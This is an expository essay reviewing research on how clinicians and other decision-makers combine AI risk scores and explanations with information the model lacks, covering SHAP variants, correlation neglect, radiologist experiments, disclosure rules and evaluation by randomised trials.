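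Without a model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. Deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, reduced accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

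The clinicians had laboratory results and examination findings that could have exposed the biased predictions, and the heatmaps marked parts of the image with no bearing on the diagnosis, but neither reliably protected them from being misled. The experiment used written cases with nobody's health at stake, and its models and heatmaps are now old. Still, a heatmap shows only where in the image the model found its evidence, so it can't show that the model had no blood tests. The experiment did not test whether saying so plainly would have helped.

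### Marking what the user is likely to lack

SHAP gives a long bar to any input that moves the prediction, even if the user has already taken it into account. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, propose a version that marks the inputs through which the model adds to what people know. It builds on a measure they call agent-complementary information value. For a signal V and people's decisions D,

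ACIV(V; D) = R(D, V) − R(D)

The marginal value of a signal is how much it could improve results beyond the information people already use, with their decisions standing in for that information. An analyst can estimate it by training one predictor on the decisions alone and another on the decisions and the signal, then comparing the results that the best actions based on each would achieve. The same method can show what people add to the model if the model's predictions take the place of the human decisions, and the human decisions take the place of the signal.

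In chest X-ray data, Guo and colleagues found that radiologists' written reports added information to each of five models, and vice versa. In a task of spotting faked videos, the model's predictions contained about 65% of the available value and people's judgments about 15%. After people saw the model's prediction and revised their judgments, those judgments still contained only about 30%, so people missed most of what the model could have contributed.

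ILIV-SHAP explains predictions by applying the information-value measure to one case at a time (ILIV stands for instance-level information value). While SHAP measures how far each input moves the prediction, ILIV-SHAP measures how much each input contributes to the improvement an ideal user could get from the prediction, beyond what the information already in people's decisions allows.

Suppose people value a certain kind of house at $190,000 and the model predicts $135,000. Past sales show that such houses sell for $140,000 on average, while people's valuation alone would suggest $180,000. Using the model's prediction corrects an error of $40,000, or 1.6 billion in squared dollars. Hiding one input from the model raises its prediction, and the best combined estimate becomes $170,000. That estimate is $30,000 too high, so 0.9 billion of the improvement depended on the hidden input. Like SHAP,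 ILIV-SHAP averages such amounts over the orders in which inputs can be revealed.

Guo and colleagues tested the method in a preregistered experiment with 421 Americans. Each participant valued 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with a model's prediction, and earned more for smaller errors. Everyone saw six features of each house, four of which were easy to understand, such as living area and year built. The researchers disguised the other two, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, by calling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changing their scales.

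One model used all six features, with noise added to keep it from being too accurate. The other used only the four that people could understand. Their average errors were nearly the same, at 14.3% and 14.5% of the price, but the six-feature model could improve people's guesses much more. Participants saw either no explanation, ordinary SHAP values in dollars, or SHAP values with highlights on the features for which ILIV-SHAP indicated an improvement worth at least 25 cents in bonus.

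With the six-feature model, people's errors fell by these amounts between the first guess and the second:

| Explanation | Fall in error (percentage points of the price) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 5.50 to 6.42 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 5.47 to 6.28 |
| SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 | 6.50 to 7.38 |

Ordinary SHAP values did not help. The highlights reduced errors by about one percentage point, or $2,000 on a house that sells for $200,000. With the four-feature model, errors fell by 5.31 points when people saw the highlights and by 5.96 points on average across all three displays. If the groups were of similar size, the two displays without highlights reduced errors by about one point more, on average, than the display with them. Drawing people's attention to a model's contribution seems to be a mistake when that contribution is small.

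In the experiment, the model had information that people couldn't use, and the participants had nothing that the six-feature model lacked, which is the reverse of the physician's situation with the pale patient. Guo and colleagues say that the method still needs testing where people or models have private information. The highlights are also based on guesses collected from other people beforehand, so they mark what a typical user lacks. A physician who has just read the haemoglobin result doesn't need a highlight on it, even if most of her colleagues overlook it. In the display for the four-feature model, the disguised features had "$0K" beside them, so readers had to guess whether the model hadn't used them or had never received them.

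### Showing a few facts instead of a score

A system can also show the physician a few well-chosen facts from a record too long to read, instead of a prediction. She can check these facts against the record and combine them with her own observations more easily than she could a single number. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study how to choose such facts.

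The effect of an explanation depends heavily on what the reader infers from the facts it omits. Suppose a display includes haemoglobin only when it is low. A sophisticated reader knows this rule, so she infers from a missing value that haemoglobin is normal. A naive reader uses only the facts shown and infers nothing from the omission. Guo and Spiess write I for the set of facts shown and σ for the rule that selects them. The naive reader's beliefs are then P(X | X_I), and the sophisticated reader's are P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I).

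A rule for choosing which facts to show can convey more than the facts themselves. Suppose two yes-or-no facts are unrelated and each is true of half the patients, and the system shows the first if they agree and the second if they differ. A sophisticated reader can work out both facts from whichever one appears, while a naive reader learns only one. Guo and Spiess prove that a rule designed for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones. Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is also computationally intractable in general, even if the system may show only one fact. Finding the best rule for naive readers is manageable when the number of facts is small, and Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers.

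The simulation, which had no human participants, used survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, with 44 characteristics each. Choosing ten facts separately for each home gave a simulated naive reader a loss of 0.16, where 1 is the loss with no facts. The best fixed list of ten tested gave 0.39. Showing all 43 characteristics other than the price gave 0.24, worse than showing ten chosen for each home. But the algorithm could use each home's actual market value to choose the facts that would bring the reader closest to the truth. A hospital's system wouldn't have the outcome in advance, so it could not choose facts this way.

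Guo and Spiess show that private information can only lower a sophisticated reader's expected squared error in reconstructing the machine's features. The worst case is therefore a reader with no private information. A designer who doesn't know what physicians see can choose the best rule for that reader, and no other rule will have a better worst case. However, the rule may use a line of the display to report low haemoglobin when the physician could have guessed it from the patient's colour.

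The proof does not cover naive readers, and a small example shows why. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have low haemoglobin, and 80 of those are pale. Another 80 are pale but have normal haemoglobin. The display shows haemoglobin only when it is low, so a blank means the value is normal. A naive reader does not know how the system chose what to show. When the display is blank, she puts the chance of low haemoglobin at 10% if she can't see the patient. If she sees that the patient is pale, she puts it at 50%, since 80 of the 160 pale patients have it. On the 900 blank displays, knowing this private feature, whether the patient is pale, raises her mean squared error from 0.01 to about 0.023. A line reading "Results not shown are normal" would solve the problem by telling her what a blank means.

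### The case for hiding the reasons

All this assumes that the physician only wants to be right. If she also wants to look competent, showing her the AI's reasons can do harm. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues this with a mathematical model in which a decision-maker and an AI disagree for one of two reasons. The AI may have detected something she overlooked, such as a spot on a mammogram, or both may have used the same information but weighted it differently. She can accept a correction about an overlooked spot without much embarrassment, but giving way on a question of judgment means admitting that the AI's judgment is better.

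Suppose some physicians have excellent judgment and others have worse judgment than the AI, and their superiors can't tell which is which. If everyone can see the AI's reasons, a strong physician rightly keeps to her own view when she and the AI disagree on a matter of judgment. A weak physician should defer to the AI in such cases, but she also keeps to her own view so that her superiors don't find out she is weak. If the AI shows only its recommendation, nobody can tell whether it is based on something the physician missed. Even a strong physician may then follow it for that reason, so a weak physician can follow it without revealing that her judgment is worse.

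An invented example shows when hiding the AI's reasons helps. Suppose that, in disputes about judgment, the AI is right 75% of the time against weak physicians and never against strong ones, and that 80 out of 100 disputes involve weak physicians. If all the physicians keep their own decisions, 40 are right, 20 from weak physicians and 20 from strong ones. If they all follow the AI, 60 are right. Hiding the reasons helps here, but it stops helping once weak physicians account for fewer than two thirds of the disputes. Li and colleagues' result has the same form, in that hiding the reasons improves accuracy if strong decision-makers are rare enough.

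They are clear that without such a conflict of interest, hiding the AI's reasons can make decisions worse but never better. This can happen even when the physician and the AI both advise against a biopsy. The AI may have seen a spot in the place she considers decisive, but advised against the biopsy because it considers another place decisive. She would have changed her mind if she had seen the AI's findings, but she can't learn about the spot from the recommendation alone.

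The argument also depends on superiors being able to see the physician change her mind, and on weak physicians being able to imitate strong ones. It may fail if someone later audits the decisions. Li and colleagues show that letting physicians consult the AI in private can also improve accuracy. For someone with information the model lacks, private consultation avoids the main drawback of withholding explanations, which is that she can't tell whether a bare recommendation already reflects what she has noticed.

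### Saying what the model leaves out

Bars and heatmaps describe the inputs a model has, but some users ask about inputs it lacks. Reiter's blog post *Patients want to know what information an AI model considers* describes research by his doctoral student Adarsa Sivaprasad on OPIS, an online tool that estimates a person's chance of having a baby through IVF. She analysed four years of users' comments and also conducted a survey and interviews. Users noticed that the tool had no inputs for obesity, endometriosis or polycystic ovary syndrome, and wanted to know whether they could still believe its estimate. The hotline workers had much the same question when they wanted to know what information was available to their model.

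Sivaprasad identifies several reasons that a builder might give for leaving a feature out, and each has a different consequence for the user:

| Reason for the omission | What the user should do |
|---|---|
| The data show that the feature barely changes the prediction | Leave the estimate alone |
| Scientific evidence shows that it makes no significant difference | Leave the estimate alone |
| The builders had too little good data on it | Consider adjusting, using other evidence |
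| The world has changed since the builders made the model | Find out whether the estimate still applies |

A feature can matter a great deal and still add little to the prediction because other inputs already reflect it. Someone who hears only that obesity "is not in the model" may then lower her expectations because of it, even though the estimate already largely accounts for it. The builder should say which inputs already reflect obesity.

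For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Most of the clinicians wanted to compare their patient with the people in the training data, and they asked who had been excluded from it. They also wanted specific warnings about misuse, but doubted that anyone would read disclaimers, and some expected to tire of pop-ups.

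A display should distinguish between an excluded group and an omitted input, which are easy to confuse. If the training data included patients of every weight but the model never received their weight, its scores can still be right on average across all those patients, and a physician can adjust for a particular patient. If the data included no patients with a body mass index above 30, nobody knows whether the scores are right for them even on average. All eight clinicians worked in specialised hospitals and had used AI before, so the interviews can't show how common these wishes are.

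US rules partly address this. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the Food and Drug Administration recommended telling users about relevant unknowns, such as missing or corrupted input values. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, but the independent-review condition is in the statute. Warnings about missing values can still leave out information that the software never receives for any patient. For example, software can warn that a patient has no haemoglobin result without telling the user that it has no information on pallor.

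From January 2025, a separate American rule, the health department's HTI-1, required suppliers of certified medical-record software to give users a set of "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply. These include uses to avoid, the criteria for including patients in the training data, and whether the tool uses certain inputs such as race, age or social circumstances. They don't include a list of relevant facts that the tool lacks. In December 2025 the department proposed to remove these requirements, so suppliers and hospitals need to check which still apply.

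Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, the European Union's AI Act will require providers to supply instructions that describe a system's limitations, specify its input data where appropriate, and help users interpret its output. Leaving out an important fact could count as a limitation, but the Act does not clearly require providers to list the facts a model doesn't use. A hospital that wants such a list will probably have to ask for it in its contract.

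A useful list of what a model leaves out names the few facts that users are likely to have and that may change the decision, since no list could cover everything. For the bleeding patients, the display might read, "Includes haemoglobin and fainting. Does not include the patient's appearance or anything the patient has told you today." The sepsis display would need the line "Includes your antibiotic order." Research reviewed by Guo and Spiess suggests that telling people which features an algorithm uses helps them weigh its advice. Even with the line about appearance, the physician still has to decide how much to adjust the score for pallor.

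## Weighing one's own information against the score

A physician could calculate the adjustment for pallor if she knew how common it is among patients with and without an adverse event. Of the 1,000 patients with a score of 20%, 200 have an event, and 125 of those (62.5%) are pale. Of the 800 who have no event, 125 (15.6%) are pale. Pallor is four times as common among patients who have an event, so seeing it multiplies the odds by four. A score of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, which become 1 to 1, or 50%. The general rule is

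odds given X and U = odds given X × P(U | Y = 1, X) ÷ P(U | Y = 0, X)

where P(U | Y = 1, X) is the chance of seeing the private feature in a patient who has that record and will have an event.

The multiplier depends on what the model already receives. In the earlier example of patients who came by ambulance, the score already reflected part of the information pallor provides. Among those patients, pallor is only 1.5 times as common in those who have an event as in those who don't, so it should multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of four.

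Hardly any physician has such figures for her own patients, so most people weigh the two sources by feel.

### Counting evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Amin and colleagues model its effect on decisions, with Y as a quantity such as the amount of blood a patient has lost. The evidence is many small cues of equal quality, each equal to Y plus an independent error. The human and the AI each average the cues they have. The strength of an average is its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error, so an average of 40 cues has four times the precision of an average of 10.

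Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. If H is the human's average and A is the AI's, the new part of the AI's signal is

N = (A − λH) / (1 − λ)

and its precision is

τ_N = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

where τ_A and τ_H are the precisions of A and H. A perfect user extracts N and weights it by its precision. If τ₀ is the precision of the estimate she would make without any cues, her expected squared error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H + τ_N).

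A user with correlation neglect gives A its full weight, as though all of the AI's cues were new to her. With T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, her expected squared error is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

If the sources really were independent, it would be 1/T. The second term is the penalty for overlap.

Suppose a physician has 40 cues, the AI has 10, and the starting estimate is worth another 10. The precisions are then 4, 1 and 1. On her own, the physician has an expected loss of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.200. With the AI, it depends on the overlap:

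| Overlap | AI cues she already has | Perfect user | User with correlation neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 10 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 5 of 10 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| 0.9 | 9 of 10 | 0.200 | 0.217 |

The physician's net gain from the AI is its marginal value minus the penalty for misusing it. With an overlap of 0.5, the marginal value is 0.010 and the penalty is 0.005, so she benefits. With an overlap of 0.9, the marginal value is 0.0005 and the penalty is 0.017, so she would do better without the AI.

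A truthful signal can increase her expected loss if she counts shared cues twice. On her own, she gives each of her 40 cues a weight of 1/50. If the AI has nine of the same cues and she ignores the overlap, she acts as though she had 60 separate pieces of evidence, giving each shared cue a weight of 2/60 and every other cue 1/60. The errors in the nine shared cues then contribute 0.100 to her expected loss, up from 0.036, while the contribution of everything else falls from 0.164 to 0.117. Her total expected loss rises from 0.200 to 0.217. She also becomes overconfident, because she believes it has fallen to 0.167.

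Amin and colleagues describe what happens as the AI improves and the user goes on ignoring the overlap. If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps her. Above one half, a weak AI does harm, and it starts to help only when its precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). A strong enough AI eventually does better alone than she does with its help. These are the thresholds for the physician in the example:

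| Overlap | AI precision above which it helps her | AI precision above which it does better alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 9.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With an overlap of 0.7, combining the physician and the AI is best when the AI's precision is between 2.0 and 4.8. This range disappears at an overlap of 0.9, and above that the hospital should rely only on whichever of the two is more precise. In general, the range disappears at an overlap of ½ + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)).

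The prediction that the AI will eventually do better alone than with a physician follows entirely from correlation neglect. A physician who used the AI perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, because she has its signal as well as her own. By assumption, the AI improves while the physician learns nothing about how to use it.

Improving the AI doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. If the physician knows 60% of the cues in the hospital's records, an AI that receives a random share of those cues has an overlap of about 0.6, however large the share. New kinds of input can change the overlap. For example, a camera that captures only what the physician can see would raise it. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what people miss, which would lower it. They leave measuring overlap in real work to later research, so a hospital can't yet look up which row of the table applies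 to it.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how professionals combine an AI's predictions with information the AI lacks. They recruited 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Across four conditions, they also saw the AI's predictions, the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both, or neither.

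The AI, CheXpert, received only the X-ray, and the researchers told the radiologists so. Only the radiologists could therefore have the patient's history, which the researchers could provide or withhold to measure its value. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and, unless they had definitely ruled it out, said whether to treat or follow up.

The experiment had three designs:

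| Design | Radiologists | Cases for each radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 cases, 15 in each condition, with no repeats |
| 2 | 33 | 60 cases, each read in all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 cases, each read first without the AI and then with it |

Radiologists read the same cases more than once in the second and third designs, so the researchers could compare each radiologist's judgment of a case with and without the AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which reanalyses the public version of the data, Collab-CXR, counts 314,400 assessments on the 15 tasks for which the AI made predictions, equivalent to 20,960 case readings.

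Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced chest radiologists. They averaged the probabilities the five gave and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%.

The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses on average, but the AI's predictions did not, even though they were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did move their probability estimates towards the AI's predictions. This improved their diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and made those who were confident less accurate.

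The benefit of the history calls for some caution. Giving it to participants may bring them closer to the five experts partly because the experts worked from the same documents. However, the researchers report similar results with several other ways of constructing the standard.

### Two errors that partly cancel

To find out why the AI didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the radiologists' probabilities:

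log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from own information)

The AI's likelihood ratio is the probability that it would make its prediction if the patient has the condition, divided by the probability that it would do so if the patient does not. For a perfect user, b and d both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for what she has already seen.

The radiologists departed from this in two ways. They gave the AI too little weight compared with their own information, so b was smaller than d. The formula also fitted best when its likelihood ratio ignored what the radiologist had already seen, as if the AI's evidence were independent of hers. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect, which includes correlation neglect.

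Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of pneumonia at even, and the AI's prediction, taken alone, would multiply them by four. But the prediction rests largely on a shadow she has already noticed, so the right multiplier is only 1.5, which gives 60%. If she overlooks this overlap but gives the AI half weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies the odds by two, the square root of four, and gets 67%. With full weight she would get 80%, so her distrust of the AI removes most of the error from counting the shadow twice.

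For another patient, the AI has detected something she missed. The right multiplier is four, which gives 80%, but she again gives the AI half weight and reaches only 67%. Persuading her to trust the AI more would improve her estimate for this patient and worsen it for the one with the shadow. To weight the AI correctly, she has to know whether its evidence is new to her. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the AI would still help if people only underweighted it, so the harm they observed must involve some failure to account for evidence that the human and the AI share.

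In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to estimate from photographs the probability that people were over 21. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information, here an AI's recommendations.) Participants then saw the AI's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. The data contain 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the recommendation.

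Participants changed their estimates most when the recommendation contradicted a firm view, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a firm view. The odds rule instead predicts larger changes from people who are unsure. Evidence that multiplies the odds by four should move someone at 50% by 30 percentage points, but someone at 5% by only about 12. Two models designed for advice from a poorly understood source predicted the participants' answers better than the kind of formula Agarwal and colleagues used.

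This pattern would be worrying in a physician who is nearly certain because she knows a decisive fact the model lacks, since she might defer to the AI most when she should defer least. The participants, however, had no such reason for their certainty. They also showed little sign of double counting when the AI agreed with a view they held firmly, though a recommendation without a probability may encourage double counting less than a precise score does.

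### Separating the work

Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out who should diagnose each case. For every level of the AI's prediction, they compared the radiologist alone, the AI alone and the radiologist with the AI, accounting for the cost of the radiologist's time. They found that most cases should go to the radiologist alone or the AI alone. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, it would be best to send many more cases to a radiologist with AI assistance.

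Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has since argued for a clear separation of roles in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). But the experiment used an AI from 2019 that received only images. The best division of roles could be quite different for a newer system, or for one that also receives the patient's history.

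In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that a similar division worked best, with the AI deciding the cases it was confident about and people deciding the rest after seeing its prediction. Showing people the prediction added a negligible benefit beyond automating the confident cases. People responded too little to the AI mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information, and less because they underestimated the AI. Building trust in the AI would therefore address the smaller cause.

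A system can also show a prediction in a simpler form. Hoong describes a randomised experiment in which loan specialists saw a coarser version of an AI's risk score, with the cut-off chosen from theory. They made better decisions with it than with the exact score or with the loan application alone. A perfect user would never prefer the coarser version, because it contains less information. It helps only if people misuse the exact score badly enough to outweigh that loss, so a hospital should test it on its own staff before removing detail that some of them use well.

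*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that chooses, for each case, whether to consult a human, what to show her and how to combine her answer with the AI's. It cites earlier evidence that people can do better when a system tells them it has deferred a case but hides its prediction. In three tests, one using recorded interactions between radiologists and an AI, the proposed policies did as well as or better than the alternatives tested.

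### Why one fixed weight is wrong

Many people combine their own forecast with an algorithm's by choosing a value between the two. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call this naive advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. It works badly when a person's private information matters in only some cases.

In an invented example, a shop manager forecasts weekly sales. She knows when there is a local festival, which adds 60 sales, but the algorithm does not. She also overestimates ordinary demand by 20 sales.

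| | Actual sales | Algorithm | Manager | 60% manager, 40% algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week (8 in 10) | 100 | 100 | 120 | 112 |
| Festival week (2 in 10) | 160 | 100 | 180 | 148 |

A weight of 60% on the manager's forecast gives the lowest mean squared error of any fixed weight, but the combined forecast is still off by 12 every week. In ordinary weeks she knows nothing that the algorithm lacks, so any weight on her forecast adds her error. In festival weeks the average uses only part of what she knows. If she starts from the algorithm's forecast and adds 60 when there is a festival, she is right every week.

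In this example, the averaged forecast beats both the manager's and the algorithm's because, in festival weeks, one is too high and the other too low. A manager who checked only for complementarity would conclude that averaging works well and miss the much better method.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran online experiments in which participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended towards naive advice weighting, averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it worked. This helped them see when to depart from its predictions and reduced their error by 25%. In a third, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and use only their private information to decide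 how far to depart from the algorithm, which reduced error by 34%.

A list of features is much easier to produce than an explanation of a model, so a gain of 25% is impressive. But the gain depends on how much the missing information is worth. In the census-income experiment, where the missing attribute was worth little, telling people about it made no detectable difference.

Adjusting the algorithm's output only for private information also assumes that the algorithm uses the shared information better than the person does. The manager should discard her own forecast of ordinary demand because it is less accurate than the algorithm's. A physician who interprets a chart better than a crude score does would make less accurate judgments by setting aside her own reading of it.

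### Reminding people what the model lacks

People can use information that a model lacks. In a house-price experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, participants also had photographs of the houses. Holstein and colleagues count it among the studies in which people successfully combined contextual information with an AI's recommendations. Their own experiment tested whether reminding people about the information the model lacked would help further.

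In one experiment, 664 Americans predicted the sale prices of 24 houses in Ames, Iowa. They saw eight features of each house and the prediction of a model that had only five of them, lacking the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. Participants learned the actual price after each of the first 12 houses but not after the last 12, which were the test.

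The researchers balanced the houses so that adding the missing features would raise the model's estimate for half and lower it for the other half. No one could therefore do well by always guessing above the model. One group got no prompts. Another saw a single message at the start naming the three features the model lacked. A third saw this message and a reminder beside every house, with the three features highlighted.

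The constant reminders changed how people reached their answers. In that group, the error left unexplained when predicting participants' answers from the model's prediction and the three missing features fell by almost half. The change came from the 172 participants who had spent a lot of time browsing houses for sale. Without constant reminders, some of them largely disregarded the model. One wrote that its predictions didn't help because they were missing information.

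Neither the single message nor the constant reminders significantly improved accuracy over no prompts. Participants' predictions were closer to the true price than the model's by an average of $17,466 without prompts, $15,560 with the single message and $20,226 with constant reminders. Among the less experienced participants, the single message increased the error. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it made these people aware that something was missing and led them to adjust in the wrong way, while constant reminders of the specific features prevented this.

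The prompts may have shown no effect because the task was easy. With only eight features and 12 rounds of feedback, participants in every group learned to account for the bathrooms and the materials rating, which left little for the prompts to improve. A physician faces far more information and often never learns the outcome. Reminders might help her more, but she would have less chance to discover that she is adjusting the score badly.

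Heating type shows another limit of such reminders. It predicted prices well on its own, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points because other features already contained most of the same information. Listing it in a prompt alongside the materials rating suggests that both deserve attention. During training, the prompts seem to have led less experienced participants to try using heating type, and those participants apparently stopped once the feedback showed that it didn't help.

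One experienced participant in the group with constant reminders described a good way to do this, which was to treat the model's prediction as the price of a house with average values for the missing features, then raise or lower it according to the actual values.

### Looking less after seeing the score

These participants had the missing features on the screen, but a physician often has to look for them, for example by examining the patient, phoning a relative or reading old letters. Seeing the score first can change whether she looks.

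Suppose half the patients with a certain complaint need to be admitted, and a careful examination shows which ones. The physician considers the effort of examining a patient equivalent to 0.3 wrong decisions. Without a score or an examination she would be wrong half the time, so she examines every patient and makes no errors. The hospital then introduces a model that divides the patients into a group with a 75% chance of needing admission and another with a 25% chance. If she relies on the score alone, she is wrong for a quarter of the patients. Examining a patient would now prevent an average of 0.25 errors, which is less than the 0.3 she assigns to the effort, so she stops examining them. Her total loss, including effort, falls from 0.30 to 0.25 per patient, but her error rate rises from zero to 25%.

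The model gave her accurate information, and she responded sensibly by her own standards. But the patients are worse off, and the hospital probably cares more about their outcomes than about the few minutes she saved.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study when this can happen. They measure the quality of the final decision without counting the effort behind it, since an organisation usually sees only the decision. They assume that the effort of gathering information depends on how much uncertainty it removes, so a physician who is already 75% sure needs less effort to become certain than one who is 50% sure. Under this assumption, accurate advice never lowers the quality of decisions if there are only two possible states, such as ill and healthy. This result doesn't cover the physician in the example above, because her examination takes the same effort however sure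 she is.

With three states, advice can do harm even under Chen and colleagues' assumption. In their example, a treatment slightly benefits the 30% of patients who are at low risk, greatly benefits the 10% who are severely ill, and harms the other 60%. Without advice, the physician gathers some information before she decides. Advice can make her sure enough to stop gathering it, even though more information would have improved her decision. If she must instead identify which condition a patient has, and some conditions are more serious than others, advice can do harm when there are four possible conditions. It may shift her attention from the most important distinctions to a less important one.

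Where harm is possible, decisions can get worse as advice goes from useless to moderately informative, and recover only when it becomes more informative still. Advice that takes less effort to interpret can also lead to worse decisions, so making a score easier to read won't necessarily improve them.

Radiologists behave somewhat as the theory suggests a calculating person might, even when the private information is on the screen. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports an experiment that varied radiologists' access to AI predictions and clinical history. Without the AI, the history improved their agreement with a fully informed benchmark most in the cases where the history was most useful. When the AI's predictions appeared with the history, the pattern reversed, and radiologists moved further from the benchmark in those same cases.

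Radiologists rely less on a patient's history when they see an AI's prediction, and part of this decline is rational, because a more precise AI reading of the image leaves less for the history to contribute. But *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* estimates the decline at about 2.6 times what a Bayesian calculation would justify. It occurred at every level of diagnostic ambiguity and in all but the most skilled groups of radiologists. The radiologists worked as actively as before but engaged less with the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's prediction.

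This result is compatible with the finding that radiologists give AI too little weight. A radiologist may adjust her estimate towards a prediction less than its accuracy warrants and still neglect the patient's history because the prediction has drawn her attention to the image.

### Adjusting for one patient

These findings suggest a procedure, although none of the experiments tested it as a whole. Before the score appears, the physician examines the patient and writes down what she has noticed and how likely she thinks an event is, for example "pale, fainted, low haemoglobin, about 60%". Because she has already examined the patient, the score can't discourage her from doing so. But a written estimate alone won't make her weigh the score correctly. Participants in the photograph experiment always recorded their own view first, and they still shifted their view most when a recommendation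 contradicted one they held firmly.

The system then shows a score of 20%. She checks whether the score already accounts for each item in her notes. The model receives haemoglobin and fainting, so she crosses them out. If she thinks the haemoglobin value is wrong, perhaps because somebody mixed up two samples, she should correct it and have the system recalculate the score. For pallor, she also checks whether an input such as arrival by ambulance partly reflects it.

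Finally, she starts from the score and adjusts only for pallor, which the score doesn't already reflect. If the hospital has recorded pallor for patients with this score, she can use the 50% event rate among the pale ones directly. Averaging her 60% with the model's 20% would give 40%, which is too low, and counting all three observations as new evidence would give a figure well above 50%. Without such data, she has to estimate how much more common pallor is among patients who go on to have an event than among patients with similar records who don't. She can easily overestimate this, because people remember the pale patients who did badly.

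The absence of a private feature is also evidence. A patient with a score of 20% who isn't pale has a risk of 10%. If the physician raises her estimate to 50% for the 250 pale patients but leaves the other 750 at 20%, her average estimate is 27.5%, above the true rate of 20%. When a score is calibrated for her patients, correct adjustments at each score must average zero. A hospital can check whether her adjustments do if it records her first estimate, the score and her final estimate.

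## Measuring the combined decisions in use

Physicians' adjustments can average zero at every score without improving any decisions. To find out whether decisions have improved, a hospital has to compare the physician alone, the model alone, and the physician with the score. Suppose errors add up to a loss of 700 per 1,000 patients when physicians decide alone and 620 when they also have the score. The score helps them, but if the loss would be 500 with the model alone, the hospital would do better still by letting the model decide. It would miss this if it compared only the first two figures.

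### What records miss and trials identify

If physicians used private features, an analyst can't get the missing figure from the hospital's records. In the earlier example, physicians sent home 750 of 1,000 patients with identical records, and 95 of the 750 (12.7%) had an adverse event. An analyst compares the physicians with a rule that also admits 250 patients, chosen at random because the records are identical. The true rate among all 1,000 patients is 20%, so the rule would have led to 150 events among the 750 patients it sent home. But the analyst applies the recorded rate of 12.7% to those patients, expects 95 events, as many as the physicians had, and wrongly concludes that the physicians' judgment added nothing.

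A randomised trial avoids this problem. If a coin flip determines whether the physician sees the score, the two groups of patients are alike on average, even in features that nobody recorded. The effect of offering the score is then

E[loss | score available] − E[loss | score not available]

This average includes cases in which the physician ignored the score. It doesn't show how the model would do alone. Measuring that would require a third group of patients for whom the hospital follows the model's decision. The average also doesn't show why the score helped. The score may have summarised a chart that physicians hadn't read, or saved them time that they spent looking at the patient.

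### A trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested a risk score in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The score runs from 1 to 20 and ranks children by their predicted chance of entering foster care within two years. It is based mainly on the household's past contact with child protection. The workers know the new allegation, but the model doesn't receive it because the text of the call never reaches the state servers that compute the score. The workers could already look up nearly everything the model used, so the score gave them a summary of the household's history.

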